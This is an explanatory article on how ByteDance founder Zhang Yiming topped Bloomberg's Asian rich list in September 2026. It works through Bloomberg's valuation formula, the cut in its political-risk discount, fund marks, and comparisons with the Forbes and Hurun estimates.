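# How ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming became Asia's richest person in 2026

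## Zhang Yiming, ByteDance and the September 2026 ranking

Zhang Yiming is a Chinese software engineer and entrepreneur who founded ByteDance, the company behind the short-video app TikTok. In mid-September 2026 he became the richest person in Asia on the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, a daily ranking of the world's richest people. Nearly all of his fortune is a stake of about 21% in ByteDance. ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so the value of his fortune is an estimate, and much of the argument over what his rise means depends on how people calculate it.

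Bloomberg put Zhang, 43, at $105.5 billion and the previous leader, the Indian industrialist Gautam Adani, at $104.8 billion. Devadasan (2026), in *TikTok billionaire Zhang Yiming overtakes Gautam Adani to become Asia’s richest person*, dates the ranking to September 15; Bloomberg published its own article on the change the next day. Zhang had never topped the Asian ranking before, according to Daily FT's *ByteDance Founder Zhang Yiming becomes Asia’s richest person* (2026). Mukesh Ambani of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries ranked third, followed by Tadashi Yanai, whose company owns the clothing chain Uniqlo, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

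Zhang led Adani by only $0.7 billion, less than 1% of either fortune. Hindustan Times' *Gautam Adani no longer richest Asian. This businessman has overtaken him* (2026) reported that Zhang ranked 18th in the world and Adani 20th, with the American broker Thomas Peterffy between them. Rounded to the nearest billion, all three had $105 billion. A 1% change in the estimated value of ByteDance moves Zhang's fortune by about $1 billion, so the order of the two men means little. The size of Zhang's fortune is more interesting, because it was less than $60 billion on the same index eighteen months earlier.

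### Zhang and his company

Zhang studied at Nankai University in Tianjin and founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012. Liang Rubo, a university friend and co-founder, succeeded him as chief executive and chairman in 2021. Zhang stepped down as chief executive to concentrate on long-term strategy, corporate culture and social responsibility, according to Asia News Network's *ByteDance founder becomes China's richest person* (2025). He told employees in 2021 that he was not very social and preferred being online, reading, listening to music and thinking about future possibilities. He has kept a low profile since and, according to press reports, lives in Singapore.

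How much of ByteDance Zhang still runs is less clear. Fortune's *Zhang Yiming*, a 2025 profile, describes him as reportedly still involved in the company's decisions, and cites Reuters for the suggestion that he holds a majority of the voting shares. Both points rest on press reports, because ByteDance is private and files no public statement of who controls its votes. Zhang could own 21% of the company and hold a majority of the votes if his shares carried extra votes (nearly four each, if everyone else's carried one). His votes make no direct difference to his net worth, because Bloomberg's figure depends on how much of ByteDance he owns.

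ByteDance's first big success was Toutiao, a Chinese news app. Its software chose what to show each reader based on which articles they had opened and how long they had stayed. Older news sites had relied on editors to make that choice, and social networks had relied on a user's friends. ByteDance then applied its method to short videos, launching Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok abroad in 2017. Both apps earn most of their money from advertising. More than a billion people use TikTok every day and hundreds of millions use Douyin, according to *Billionaire TikTok founder is now the richest person in all of Asia* (Burleigh, 2026).

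More recently ByteDance has moved into generative AI, with the assistant Doubao, the video generator Seedance and a cloud business, Volcano Engine, that sells access to its models. In accounts of Zhang's wealth, "AI" usually refers to these newer products. But the feeds of Toutiao, Douyin and TikTok also run on machine learning, and did so for years before Doubao existed. ByteDance has always sold advertising around its AI-driven feeds, so its AI business is hard to separate from its older business.

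A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or see the app banned. Early in 2026, ByteDance transferred parts of the US operations to American investors, which, as Daily FT notes, eased the uncertainty over the app's future there. Investors who raised their estimates of ByteDance's worth in 2026 could have been responding to this as easily as to Doubao.

### Net worth without a share price

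A person's net worth is what they own minus what they owe. Their stake in a company is the share of it they own, and the company's valuation is the total value put on it, usually the price per share times the number of shares.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and an investor buys ten of them at $50 each. At that price, the company's valuation is $50,000. A founder with 210 shares has a 21% stake, worth $10,500. If the founder also has $1,000 in the bank and owes $500, the founder's net worth is $11,000. A year later, another investor buys ten shares at $60 each. That price is used to value all 1,000 shares, so the valuation rises to $60,000 and the founder's stake to $12,600. The founder's net worth is now $13,100, although the founder hasn't sold any shares or received any money. The founder might not be able to sell all 210 shares at $60, because a seller of so large a block often has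 to accept less.

A listed company has a new market price every trading day, and a rich list can follow that price directly, as Ambani's fortune shows. On Monday, November 2, 2026, shares in Reliance Industries rose by nearly 12% after strong quarterly results, adding more than $19 billion to the company's market value. Gupta (2026) reported in *Mukesh Ambani becomes Asia's richest person again, overtakes TikTok owner Zhang Yiming* that by the next day Forbes, which runs its own real-time ranking, had raised its estimate of Ambani's wealth by $8.5 billion.

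ByteDance has no such daily price. Its shares trade only occasionally, when investors sell them privately to each other or the company buys some back from investors and staff. Investment funds that hold ByteDance shares also value them in their own accounts, and some publish the figure. Estimates of Zhang's stake have to be based on these figures, which appear at different times and may not agree. An estimate can therefore stay the same for weeks while the business changes, then jump in a week when little has happened.

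### From $13 billion to $105.5 billion

Bloomberg began tracking Zhang's fortune in March 2019. Its estimates since then include the following.

| Date | Net worth on Bloomberg's index | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | $13 billion | Start of tracking |
| March 2025 | $57.5 billion | First in China, third in Asia |
| June 2026 | $92.8 billion | Second in Asia |
| September 2026 | $105.5 billion | First in Asia, 18th in the world |

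Zhang's fortune grew slightly more than eightfold, by $92.5 billion, and the growth sped up. He gained $44.5 billion in the six years to March 2025, an average of about 28% a year, and another $48 billion in the following eighteen months, an annual rate of about 50%. More than half of the increase therefore came while Chinese companies were competing hardest over AI assistants. This timing makes AI a plausible explanation but does not prove it.

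Zhang's wealth also grew in jumps. In March 2025, he passed the bottled-water billionaire Zhong Shanshan and Tencent's Ma Huateng to become the richest person in China. His estimated wealth had risen by more than $10 billion after Bloomberg analyzed investors' valuations of ByteDance, according to Asia News Network. At the beginning of June 2026, he moved ahead of Ambani, who had $86.9 billion, and ranked second in Asia behind Adani, who had $97.9 billion. *TikTok owner Zhang Yiming becomes Asia's second-richest person* (BOL News, 2026) attributed the change to a sharp rise in ByteDance's valuation amid strong global demand for its products.

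The last jump in Zhang's fortune made him Asia's richest person. His fortune grew by more than $12 billion in the first half of September, after the investment firms BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price reported new valuations of their ByteDance shares. Subtracting $12 billion from his $105.5 billion total leaves roughly $93 billion, almost exactly the figure for early June. Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was therefore about the same at the end of the summer as at the start, and then rose some 13% in about two weeks. ByteDance's prospects are unlikely to have improved that suddenly. Its value had probably been rising for some time, and the funds' new figures reached Bloomberg only in September.

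The funds' valuations describe an earlier date than the one on which Bloomberg used them, so even if Adani had lost the lead in the week after a successful Seedance release, the release would not explain it. Adani's wealth had also grown when Zhang passed him. It was $6.9 billion higher in mid-September than in early June, while Zhang's was $12.7 billion higher.

### Zhang's position since September

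By early November Zhang had lost first place on the Forbes list. Free Press Journal's *Mukesh Ambani Becomes Asia's Richest Person With $88.8 Billion Net Worth* reports that on November 3, 2026, after the surge in Reliance shares, Forbes put Ambani's fortune at $88.8 billion, Zhang's at $84 billion and Adani's at $80.1 billion. Zhang ranked 25th in the world. Before his $8.5 billion gain, Ambani had about $80.3 billion, so Forbes too had placed Zhang ahead of both Indian businessmen just before the rally.

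The change in the Forbes ranking does not show who leads Bloomberg's index, where Zhang's mid-September figure was more than $20 billion higher than his November figure at Forbes. Adding $8.5 billion to Bloomberg's June estimate of $86.9 billion for Ambani gives $95.4 billion, about $10 billion less than Zhang's September total. That sum is only a rough guide, because Ambani's wealth also changed between June and November. Reliance's digital business, Jio Platforms, listed on the stock exchange on October 28 and reportedly gained 27% on its first day.

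## How Bloomberg calculates Zhang's fortune

To estimate Zhang's fortune, Bloomberg first needs a value for ByteDance. It collects recent valuations from investors in the company, mainly funds that hold its shares, and averages them. It then takes a percentage off the average for political risk, and multiplies the remainder by Zhang's stake:

net worth = stake × valuation × (1 − discount)

A 25% discount, for example, makes the last term 0.75, so Bloomberg counts three quarters of what investors think Zhang's shares are worth.

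Press reports from March 2025, when Zhang became China's richest person, contain enough figures to test the formula. According to Pakistan Today's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming becomes China’s richest person at $57.5 billion*, Zhang owned 21% of ByteDance, and investors' valuations of the company averaged $365 billion. Bloomberg applied a 25% risk discount at the time. Multiplying $365 billion by 0.21 and then by 0.75 gives $57.5 billion, which matches Bloomberg's published figure. Without the discount, the result would have been $76.7 billion.

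ByteDance had also been buying back its own shares at a price that valued the company at $312 billion. Bloomberg may have included that valuation in its average, but it can't have used it alone, because its estimate of Zhang's fortune would then have been about $49 billion.

The match to the nearest $0.1 billion is partly luck, because a stake reported as 21% could be anything from 20.5% to 21.5%. Over that range, the formula gives between $56.1 billion and $58.9 billion. But any stake in that range requires a discount of about a quarter to give $57.5 billion.

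Fortune (2024) reported in May of that year that Zhang's 21% stake was worth more than $40 billion, based on a buyback that valued ByteDance at $268 billion. At that valuation, 21% is worth $56 billion, or $42 billion after a 25% discount. The lower number roughly matches Fortune's figure, which suggests that Fortune included the discount.

### How firm the inputs are

Zhang's stake in ByteDance is the best documented of the inputs, but Bloomberg has still had to revise its assumption about it. TikTok's chief executive put the stake at around 20% in 2023, and TikTok gave 21% in a US court filing the following year. In 2023 Bloomberg cut its estimate of Zhang's fortune by 23%, from $54.9 billion to $42.3 billion. Huxiu's *张一鸣身家逼近千亿美元，跻身亚洲第二大富豪* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, attributes the cut to American pressure on TikTok and to a change in the stake that Bloomberg assumed.

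The valuation is much less certain, because it depends on which investors Bloomberg includes and how much weight it gives each. Reports in March 2025 named BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. In June 2026, Bloomberg also used figures from HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the venture capital firm Sequoia, and the American investment firm General Atlantic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TikTok billionaire usurps Ambani as Asia’s second-richest person*. Reports of the September estimate again named only the first three firms, though they did not present the list as complete.

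The average can change when the list of investors changes, even if no investor revises its valuation. Suppose that five investors value ByteDance at $450 billion, $470 billion, $490 billion, $500 billion and $545 billion. The average is $491 billion, but it rises to $501 billion if the investor with the lowest figure drops out. With a 10% discount, that would add nearly $2 billion to Zhang's fortune.

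Bloomberg values most private companies differently, because few of them have large funds publishing a value for their shares. According to Chelsea Morin, a consultant at the research firm Helen Brown Group, Bloomberg usually finds listed companies of similar size in the same industry and compares their market value with their profits. It then applies the same ratio to the private company's profits, and adjusts the result daily as the listed companies' share prices move.

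That method could produce a very different valuation for ByteDance. The company made a profit of roughly $50 billion in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today, so a valuation of $500 billion is only about ten times its annual profit. If Bloomberg chose listed companies that traded at fifteen times their profits (an illustrative ratio), it would value ByteDance at $750 billion. Zhang's fortune after a 10% discount would then be about $142 billion.

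Bloomberg does not seem to adjust ByteDance's valuation daily, since its estimate of Zhang's fortune barely changed between early June and the September increase. Technology share prices are unlikely to have stayed flat all summer, though they could have risen and fallen back.

### Cash, tax and other assets

Bloomberg also adds dividends and the proceeds of share sales to a billionaire's net worth, and deducts tax at the highest rate, according to Morin. Zhang's proceeds from share sales may be small, as Fortune reported that the 2024 court filing showed he had kept his shares over the previous year. If he did sell, he might keep nearly all the money, because Singapore, where he reportedly lives, has no general tax on capital gains.

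Zhang also has investments outside ByteDance. In 2023 he registered Cool River Venture, a Hong Kong investment firm that invests mainly in young technology companies and AI. It received an asset management license in November 2024. Until 2023 he held 9.5% of Source Code Capital, a Chinese venture capital firm. His known donations in China total at least 920 million yuan (about $130 million), according to Huxiu. That is just over 0.1% of his estimated fortune in September.

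The March 2025 figures suggest that such assets, after debts, added little to Bloomberg's total. If Zhang's stake was 20.5%, his ByteDance shares accounted for $56.1 billion of the total, and everything else he owned, minus his debts, came to $1.4 billion. If his stake was exactly 21%, that remainder was almost zero. Bloomberg may have known of other assets and debts that roughly cancelled out, but its estimate would still have moved almost entirely with the value of ByteDance.

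Morin also describes a standard 5% discount on most private companies, because their shares are hard to sell, and a further discount for companies with assets in risky countries. If Bloomberg had taken another 5% off ByteDance in March 2025, Zhang's shares would have been worth $54.6 billion, nearly $3 billion below Bloomberg's estimate. Bloomberg probably either left out the 5% or treated it as part of the 25%.

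### The risk discount and the transfer of TikTok's US business

Bloomberg introduced the 25% discount after the US House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2024 to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app. The bill threatened ByteDance's value, but the newest fund valuations available to Bloomberg were from before the vote, so the discount was a quick way to account for the threat.

This reason for the discount weakened with time. By March 2025 the bill had been law for almost a year, and President Trump had put off the deadline for a sale only until April 5. The funds valuing ByteDance knew this and had presumably lowered their figures. Bloomberg took another 25% off those figures, so it may have counted some of the same risk twice.

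The 25% discount was also large, taking $91 billion off a valuation of $365 billion. An investor could justify it by expecting, say, a 50% chance that ByteDance would lose half its value. But the law threatened only TikTok's business in one country, not Douyin or ByteDance's other Chinese products. If the discount was too large, Bloomberg was underestimating Zhang's fortune in 2025, and some of his later gain came from correcting that estimate.

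The dispute ended in January 2026, when ByteDance handed control of TikTok's US operations to a joint venture. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX led the buyers. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, just under the limit in the US law. It also kept TikTok's American advertising and online shopping businesses, so it gave up less of its income than it would have in a full sale.

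Bloomberg lowered the discount on June 2, more than four months after the transfer. Free Malaysia Today attributes the change to the completion of the sale and to the first valuations institutional investors had published since then, which appeared in regulatory filings in late May. For most of the first half of 2026, Bloomberg was still discounting Zhang's fortune for a risk that had largely passed. His wealth therefore appeared to jump when Bloomberg lowered the discount.

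The new discount was 10%. Huxiu's *张一鸣登顶亚洲首富* (2026), an article on the September ranking, interprets it as an allowance for uncertainty in foreign markets and the difficulty of selling ByteDance's shares. That is plausible, since TikTok still faces regulators abroad and ByteDance is private, but the explanation does not come from Bloomberg.

### The June 2026 jump

Zhang's fortune rose by just over $24 billion to $92.8 billion in early June. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Billionaire Zhang Yiming's Net Worth Soars Past Mukesh Ambani's* reports that the whole increase came in a single day. Bloomberg had lowered the discount and incorporated new valuations at almost the same time, so it is unclear from the total alone how much each change contributed.

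The formula can separate them. Before the change, Zhang had about $68.8 billion. Dividing this by his 21% stake and by 0.75 gives a ByteDance valuation of about $437 billion. Dividing the new total of $92.8 billion by 0.21 and by 0.90 gives about $491 billion. The same calculation for September gives about $558 billion.

| Date | Valuation of ByteDance | Risk discount | Zhang's net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
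| March 2025 | $365 billion (reported) | 25% | $57.5 billion |
| Just before June 2, 2026 | $437 billion (estimate) | 25% | $68.8 billion |
| Early June 2026 | $491 billion (estimate) | 10% | $92.8 billion |
| Mid-September 2026 | $558 billion (estimate) | 10% | $105.5 billion |

The last three valuations are estimates worked backward from Zhang's net worth, rather than Bloomberg's figures, and they depend on his exact stake. For early June, a stake between 20.5% and 21.5% gives a valuation between $480 billion and $503 billion. This range is plausible given the prices investors were discussing. A bidder for ByteDance shares had valued the company at about $480 billion in November 2025, and General Atlantic was planning a sale at about $550 billion, according to Huxiu's June article.

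Bloomberg lowered its discount from 25% to 10%, so it counted 90% of ByteDance's value instead of 75%. That is an increase of one fifth, or $13.8 billion on $68.8 billion. The rise in the valuation from $437 billion to $491 billion added the remaining $10.2 billion.

But the calculation can just as well start with the valuation. At the old discount, the higher valuation would have raised Zhang's fortune by $8.5 billion, to $77.3 billion. Lowering the discount would then have added a fifth of this larger sum, or $15.5 billion.

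| Source of the gain | Discount lowered first | Valuation raised first |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller discount | $13.8 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Higher valuation | $10.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Total | $24.0 billion | $24.0 billion |

The answers differ by $1.7 billion because the two changes multiply each other. Investors had added about $54 billion to ByteDance's value, and Bloomberg now counted 90% of that increase instead of 75%. The $1.7 billion is Zhang's share of the extra 15%. He would not have gained it if only the valuation or only the discount had changed, so it can't correctly be assigned to either one.

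The smaller discount accounts for 57% to 64% of the jump, depending on which change is counted first. This assumes that nothing else in Bloomberg's estimate changed that day. Zhang's exact stake doesn't affect the result because it was the same before and after.

The smaller discount reflected a real drop in the risk of owning ByteDance once the threat of a US ban had gone, but it had nothing to do with AI. Any effect of AI on Zhang's fortune in June has to be in the $8.5 billion to $10.2 billion that came from higher valuations, and the end of the TikTok dispute probably raised those valuations too. ByteDance had also just given up part of its American business, which should have lowered its value, so growth elsewhere, including in AI, may have had to make up for that loss before the valuation could rise.

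### The September 2026 gain

Bloomberg again used a discount of 10% in September, according to Huxiu's article that month, so the gain of more than $12 billion came from the funds' higher valuations of ByteDance. The formula implies that their average valuation was about $67 billion higher than in early June, a rise of 14%.

Zhang's first place still depended on Bloomberg's decision in June to cut the discount from 25% to 10%. At 25%, a valuation of $558 billion would have given him $87.9 billion, nearly $17 billion less than Adani. Even at 11%, he would have had $104.3 billion, half a billion dollars less than Adani. With no discount, he would have had $117.2 billion, about $12 billion more than Adani. Bloomberg had reasons for choosing 10%, but the political risk to ByteDance probably can't be measured to within one percentage point.

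Adani's losses mattered as much as Zhang's gains. Over the summer, Adani's fortune fell by $12.6 billion while Zhang's rose by $12.7 billion. Free Malaysia Today and The National both put Adani's fortune at $117.4 billion in early June, and Huxiu's September article says it peaked at about $120 billion in June. BOL News reported $97.9 billion for early June, which would mean Adani gained $6.9 billion over the summer, but that figure is probably wrong.

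### Zhang's growth without the discount

The change in the discount also affects comparisons over longer periods. If Bloomberg had kept the discount at 25%, Zhang's fortune would have grown by $30.4 billion between March 2025 and September 2026, instead of $48 billion. The smaller discount therefore added $17.6 billion if applied to the later valuation, or $11.5 billion if applied to the earlier one. The remaining $30.4 billion to $36.5 billion came from investors valuing ByteDance more highly, whether because of AI, advertising or the TikTok settlement.

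Bloomberg's article on the September ranking, *El multimillonario desarrollador de TikTok desbanca a Adani como el más rico* (Sebastian and Yeung, 2026), describes fortunes linked to AI overtaking those from traditional industries. Bloomberg's totals seem to support a story of sudden growth during the AI boom, with the annual growth rate of Zhang's fortune rising from about 28% before March 2025 to about 50% afterward.

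Most of that acceleration comes from the discount. Bloomberg took 25% off its March 2025 figure but only 10% off its September 2026 figure. Without the discounts, Zhang's stake was worth $76.7 billion in March 2025 and $117.2 billion in September 2026, growth of about 33% a year. If the $13 billion estimate from March 2019 included no discount, the stake grew no faster during those eighteen months of the AI race than in the previous six years, when it grew by about 34% a year.

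The 2019 estimate is the weakest part of this comparison. Bloomberg may have applied its usual 5% discount for private companies, but that would lower the earlier growth rate only to about 33%. Its later change to Zhang's assumed stake could have a larger effect, because some of the growth since 2019 may come from counting his shares differently. The six-year average also doesn't show the large cut in 2023, so growth since March 2025 may still look fast compared with some of the years just before it.

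## Other rich lists and the rival fortunes

The Hurun Research Institute, which has ranked China's richest people every year since 1999, put Zhang's fortune at about $100 billion in October 2026. Forbes put it at $84 billion. Like Bloomberg, both are mainly estimating the value of his stake in ByteDance, so the differences come mostly from what each thinks the company is worth and how much, if anything, each deducts for risk.

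### Hurun's estimate

Hurun published its 2026 China list on October 27. It estimated Zhang's wealth at 670 billion yuan ($100.5 billion), 42.6% more than a year earlier, and valued ByteDance at 3.3 trillion yuan ($495 billion), according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s Zhang Regains Crown as China’s Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026). Hurun calculated everyone's wealth as of September 1, eight weeks before it published the list.

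Rupert Hoogewerf, Hurun's chairman, described Zhang's stake as more than 20%. Dividing 670 billion by 3.3 trillion gives 20.3%, so Hurun seems to have counted the full value of Zhang's shares. If it had applied a 10% discount, as Bloomberg does, the stake would have to be 22.6%, above the 21% in TikTok's court filing. A 21% stake would imply a discount of only about 3%.

Hurun's valuation of ByteDance is within 1% of the $491 billion that Bloomberg's formula implies for early June. Bloomberg still estimated Zhang's fortune at around $93 billion at the end of August, but without its discount for political risk the estimate would have been about $103 billion. The two publishers therefore probably agreed on ByteDance's value on September 1 and differed on whether to apply the discount.

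Hurun's growth rate of 42.6% is in yuan. Zhang had 470 billion yuan on the previous year's list, according to Yicai Global's *Bottled Water Tycoon Zhong Shanshan Overtakes Zhang Yiming*, or about $66 billion at the exchange rate in that article. His fortune grew more in dollars, by about 52%, because the yuan had strengthened. Zhang's gain of 200 billion yuan was the largest on the 2026 list and nearly a tenth of the total increase for all 1,529 people on it.

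Hurun also publishes a global list, which ranked Zhang 25th with $79 billion, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026* (2026). The list was based on wealth as of January 15, 2026. With a 20.3% stake and no discount, $79 billion implies that ByteDance was worth about $390 billion. That is low, since a bidder had valued the company at about $480 billion two months earlier. Hurun may have used an older valuation or taken about 19% off the bidder's price. If it applied a discount in January and dropped it by September, some of Zhang's gain on Hurun's lists came from the change of method, as it did on Bloomberg's index in June.

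Fortune (2026) reports that Hurun checks its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts, and acknowledges that the list has limitations. Those checks could help establish who owns what, but they can't produce a market price for ByteDance.

### Forbes's estimate

Forbes ranked Zhang as China's richest person in January 2026, with $69.3 billion, according to The Standard (2026). He was just ahead of the bottled-water billionaire Zhong Shanshan, who had $68 billion. Khương (2026), in *5 richest billionaires in China own more than 251 billion USD*, gives the same figure for Zhang on July 25. Between those dates, ByteDance handed over control of TikTok's US operations, and Bloomberg raised its own estimate of Zhang's wealth by $24 billion in a day.

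Forbes then raised its estimate of Zhang's fortune by 21% in less than eight weeks. The estimate had reached $84 billion by September 16, according to Huxiu, and was the same on November 3.

Reports of these figures don't include Forbes's valuations of ByteDance, but they may have been $330 billion and $400 billion, because 21% of those amounts is exactly $69.3 billion and $84 billion. A fortune given to the nearest $0.1 billion would equal 21% of a multiple of $10 billion by chance only about one time in 21. The second match is weaker evidence because some reports give the $84 billion only as an approximate figure.

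Forbes may therefore have multiplied Zhang's stake by a single round valuation, such as the price in a buyback or a reported deal, with no discount. An average of several funds' valuations would rarely be so round. But Forbes could also have applied a discount to a higher valuation, such as 25% off $440 billion, which also gives $330 billion.

### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates for 2026 by date. The valuations marked as estimates are calculated backward from Zhang's net worth. The calculations for Forbes and Hurun's global list assume no discount.

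| List | Date | Valuation of ByteDance | Discount | Zhang's net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes | January and July | $330 billion (estimate) | Unknown | $69.3 billion |
| Hurun global list | January 15 | $390 billion (estimate) | Unknown | $79 billion |
| Bloomberg | Early June | $491 billion (estimate) | 10% | $92.8 billion |
| Hurun China list | September 1 | $495 billion (reported) | Apparently none | $100.5 billion |
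| Bloomberg | Mid-September | $558 billion (estimate) | 10% | $105.5 billion |
| Forbes | September 16 and November 3 | $400 billion (estimate) | Unknown | $84 billion |

Hurun's September figure and Bloomberg's differ by only 5%, partly because larger differences cancel out. Bloomberg's higher valuation of ByteDance would add $12.8 billion to Hurun's estimate, and its slightly larger stake would add another $3.9 billion. Bloomberg's discount takes off $11.7 billion, leaving its estimate $5 billion above Hurun's.

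The gap between Bloomberg and Forbes is much larger, at $21.5 billion. Huxiu attributes it mainly to different valuations of ByteDance, which fits the numbers. If Forbes had also used a 10% discount, it would have valued the company at about $444 billion, still $114 billion less than Bloomberg. To get from Bloomberg's valuation to a fortune of $84 billion, Forbes would have needed a 28% discount, larger than the one Bloomberg dropped in June.

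Zhong Shanshan's fortune is a useful comparison because his main company, Nongfu Spring, is publicly listed. Forbes estimated it at $57.3 billion in July, Hurun at $61.5 billion for September 1, and Bloomberg at $59.1 billion in mid-September. The highest estimate is only 7% above the lowest, although the dates differ. Bloomberg's September estimate for Zhang was 26% above the one Forbes published at almost the same time.

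All three publishers nevertheless ranked Zhang as the richest person in China in 2026. He led Zhong by $12 billion on Forbes's list in July, by more than $46 billion according to Bloomberg in September, and by about $39 billion on Hurun's list in October. His position is therefore much more secure in China than in Asia.

### First place in Asia on different lists

Hurun's October list covers only China, so it doesn't rank Zhang against Adani or Ambani. Forbes and Bloomberg rank people across Asia, and in early June 2026 they put different people first.

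Masayoshi Son had just overtaken Ambani on Forbes's list. SoftBank had become Japan's most valuable listed company, ahead of Toyota, after its shares reached a record high. Ada Derana's *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son Becomes Asia’s Richest Person Amid AI Boom* (2026), a reprinted Forbes article, put Son at $97 billion and Ambani at $90 billion. Forbes's real-time list put Son at $100.7 billion on June 2, according to Deep News' *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son Reclaims Title as Asia's Richest Person with AI Gambit*.

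SoftBank's shares fell that Thursday, and Son lost first place within days. IANS's *Gautam Adani is richest in Asia with net worth at $89.2 billion* (2026) reports that by June 7 Adani was first on Forbes's list, with Ambani second and Son third. The National's *TikTok billionaire overtakes Mukesh Ambani as Asia's second richest person* (2026) reports that Adani was already well ahead on Bloomberg's index on June 3.

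| Person | Bloomberg, June 3 | Forbes, early June |
|---|---|---|
| Gautam Adani | $117.4 billion | $89.2 billion (June 7) |
| Zhang Yiming | $92.8 billion | Probably $69.3 billion |
| Mukesh Ambani | $86.9 billion | $88 billion (June 7) |
| Masayoshi Son | No more than $86.9 billion | $100.7 billion (June 2), $87 billion (June 7) |

Bloomberg and Forbes nearly agreed about Ambani but were $28 billion apart on Adani, whose wealth is also mostly in listed companies. Six Adani Group companies had a combined market value of about $191 billion that week, according to The Hitavada's *Adani is richest in Asia* (2026). Bloomberg's estimate of Adani's fortune equals about 61% of that value and Forbes's about 47%. The share prices are public, but the publishers may disagree about which of the family's shares to count as Adani's own, or about how much debt to subtract.

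Because Forbes has lower figures for both men, Zhang may have led its Asian ranking in September too. In June, Forbes's figure for Adani was about 76% of Bloomberg's. The same proportion of Bloomberg's September figure is just under $80 billion, below the $84 billion Forbes gave Zhang. *TikTok Founder Zhang Yiming Overtakes Gautam Adani* (Yadav, 2026) reports that Ambani had $81.3 billion on Bloomberg's index in mid-September. Forbes probably had him at a similar level. Son had dropped to sixth in Asia on Bloomberg's index, with $53.9 billion. Forbes had Zhang first by early November, just before the rally in Reliance's shares.

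### Adani's rise and fall

Adani had been the richest Asian on Bloomberg's index for only five months when Zhang passed him. Adani overtook Ambani in April 2026, with $92.6 billion to Ambani's $90.8 billion, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Gautam Adani turns Asia’s richest, overtakes Mukesh Ambani* (2026). By June 3 he had $117.4 billion. The Hitavada reports that his fortune grew by nearly $10 billion that spring after the US Justice Department dismissed fraud charges.

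BOL News put Adani's fortune at only $97.9 billion in early June, but it may have used an old figure. His fortune must have passed $97.9 billion as it rose from $92.6 billion to $117.4 billion.

Most of Adani's later losses seem to have come late in the summer. According to Huxiu, his group lost about $15 billion of market value after the index provider MSCI adjusted its indexes at the end of August. Many investment funds copy MSCI's indexes and must sell shares in a company when MSCI reduces the company's weight in them. Rising oil prices and bond yields then led to a wider sell-off, which lowered the group's share prices further.

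If Adani owned about 61% of the group's value, as Bloomberg's June figure suggests, his share of the $15 billion loss was about $9 billion. That is around 60% of the fall in his fortune from its June peak of about $120 billion to mid-September.

The Indian rupee could also have contributed. Shares in Adani's companies trade in rupees, but Bloomberg values fortunes in dollars, so a 1% fall in the rupee takes about $1 billion off his fortune even if share prices don't change. Huxiu doesn't mention the currency among the causes, and its effect over the summer is unclear.

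### How small the lead was

A drop of about $3.7 billion, or 0.7%, in ByteDance's $558 billion valuation would have erased Zhang's $0.7 billion lead over Adani. Funds' estimates of the company's value can easily differ by ten times that drop.

Adani would also have stayed first if Bloomberg had used the slightly smaller stake of 20.3% that Hurun's figures imply. With the same valuation and discount, Bloomberg would have put Zhang's fortune at about $102 billion.

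An ordinary day on the Indian stock market could have done the same. Around the time Adani took first place on Forbes's list in June, shares in five of his companies rose by between 1.1% and 6.9%, adding nearly $5 billion to their combined value. If 61% of that is counted as Adani's, he gained about $2.9 billion, four times Zhang's lead in September.

### Daily prices and occasional valuations

The fortunes of Zhang's rivals can change sharply in a few days. On Forbes's list, Son lost $13.7 billion between June 2 and June 7, more than Zhang gained on Bloomberg's index in the first half of September. Zhang's Forbes figure was the same in July as in January, and the same in November as in mid-September.

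Between revisions to the estimate of Zhang's fortune, his rank depends almost entirely on the prices of the shares his rivals hold, so he can gain or lose first place without any news about ByteDance, as he did on Forbes's list in November.

The difference in timing also affects how Zhang compares with his rivals when markets fall. Adani lost money in a sell-off that began around the end of August. The fund valuations that raised Zhang's fortune in September probably predated it. If higher bond yields had also reduced what investors would pay for ByteDance, Bloomberg's estimate would not yet have reflected that. Some of Zhang's lead may therefore have come from comparing Adani's September share prices with ByteDance's value from earlier in the summer.

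## What investors and ByteDance itself say the shares are worth

In September 2026, the funds behind Bloomberg's estimate valued ByteDance at roughly $558 billion. Private buyers had reportedly bought shares over the summer at a valuation of about $600 billion. ByteDance was preparing to buy back shares at a $400 billion valuation. Before any discount for risk, Zhang's 21% stake was worth $117 billion at the funds' valuation, $126 billion at the private buyers' and $84 billion at ByteDance's own.

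### Fund marks

A fund mark is the value an investment fund assigns to unlisted shares it holds. American mutual funds such as Fidelity's and T. Rowe Price's let investors join or leave on any business day, so they need a value for ByteDance even when nobody is trading its shares. They estimate it from recent private sales, the company's results and the prices of similar listed companies. They report their holdings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the quarterly figures usually become public about two months after the quarter ends.

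This timetable fits the jumps in Zhang's fortune. Funds mostly publish their marks for the end of December, March and June around the end of February, May and August. Bloomberg raised its estimate of his fortune sharply in March 2025, at the start of June 2026 and in the first half of September 2026. The September ranking is therefore probably based on ByteDance's value at about the end of June, although some funds' quarters end in other months.

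*TikTok owner ByteDance is tech darling again with US400 billion plus valuation*, an early 2025 Bloomberg article in The Standard, reports that Fidelity valued ByteDance at more than $410 billion and T. Rowe Price at more than $450 billion, based on filings from November 2024. SoftBank's Vision Fund, which invests in technology companies, raised its valuation to over $400 billion in December 2024.

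SoftBank valued TikTok's US business at zero, because the law was supposed to shut the app down, and took into account ByteDance's strong revenue growth and Doubao's potential. So at least one large investor was including AI in its valuation almost two years before Zhang became Asia's richest person. The article doesn't specify how much of the $400 billion SoftBank attributed to Doubao, which had 75 million regular users at the time. A fund using SoftBank's method would have had to raise its valuation after the TikTok settlement of January 2026, whatever happened to Doubao, because the American businesses that ByteDance kept are worth more than zero.

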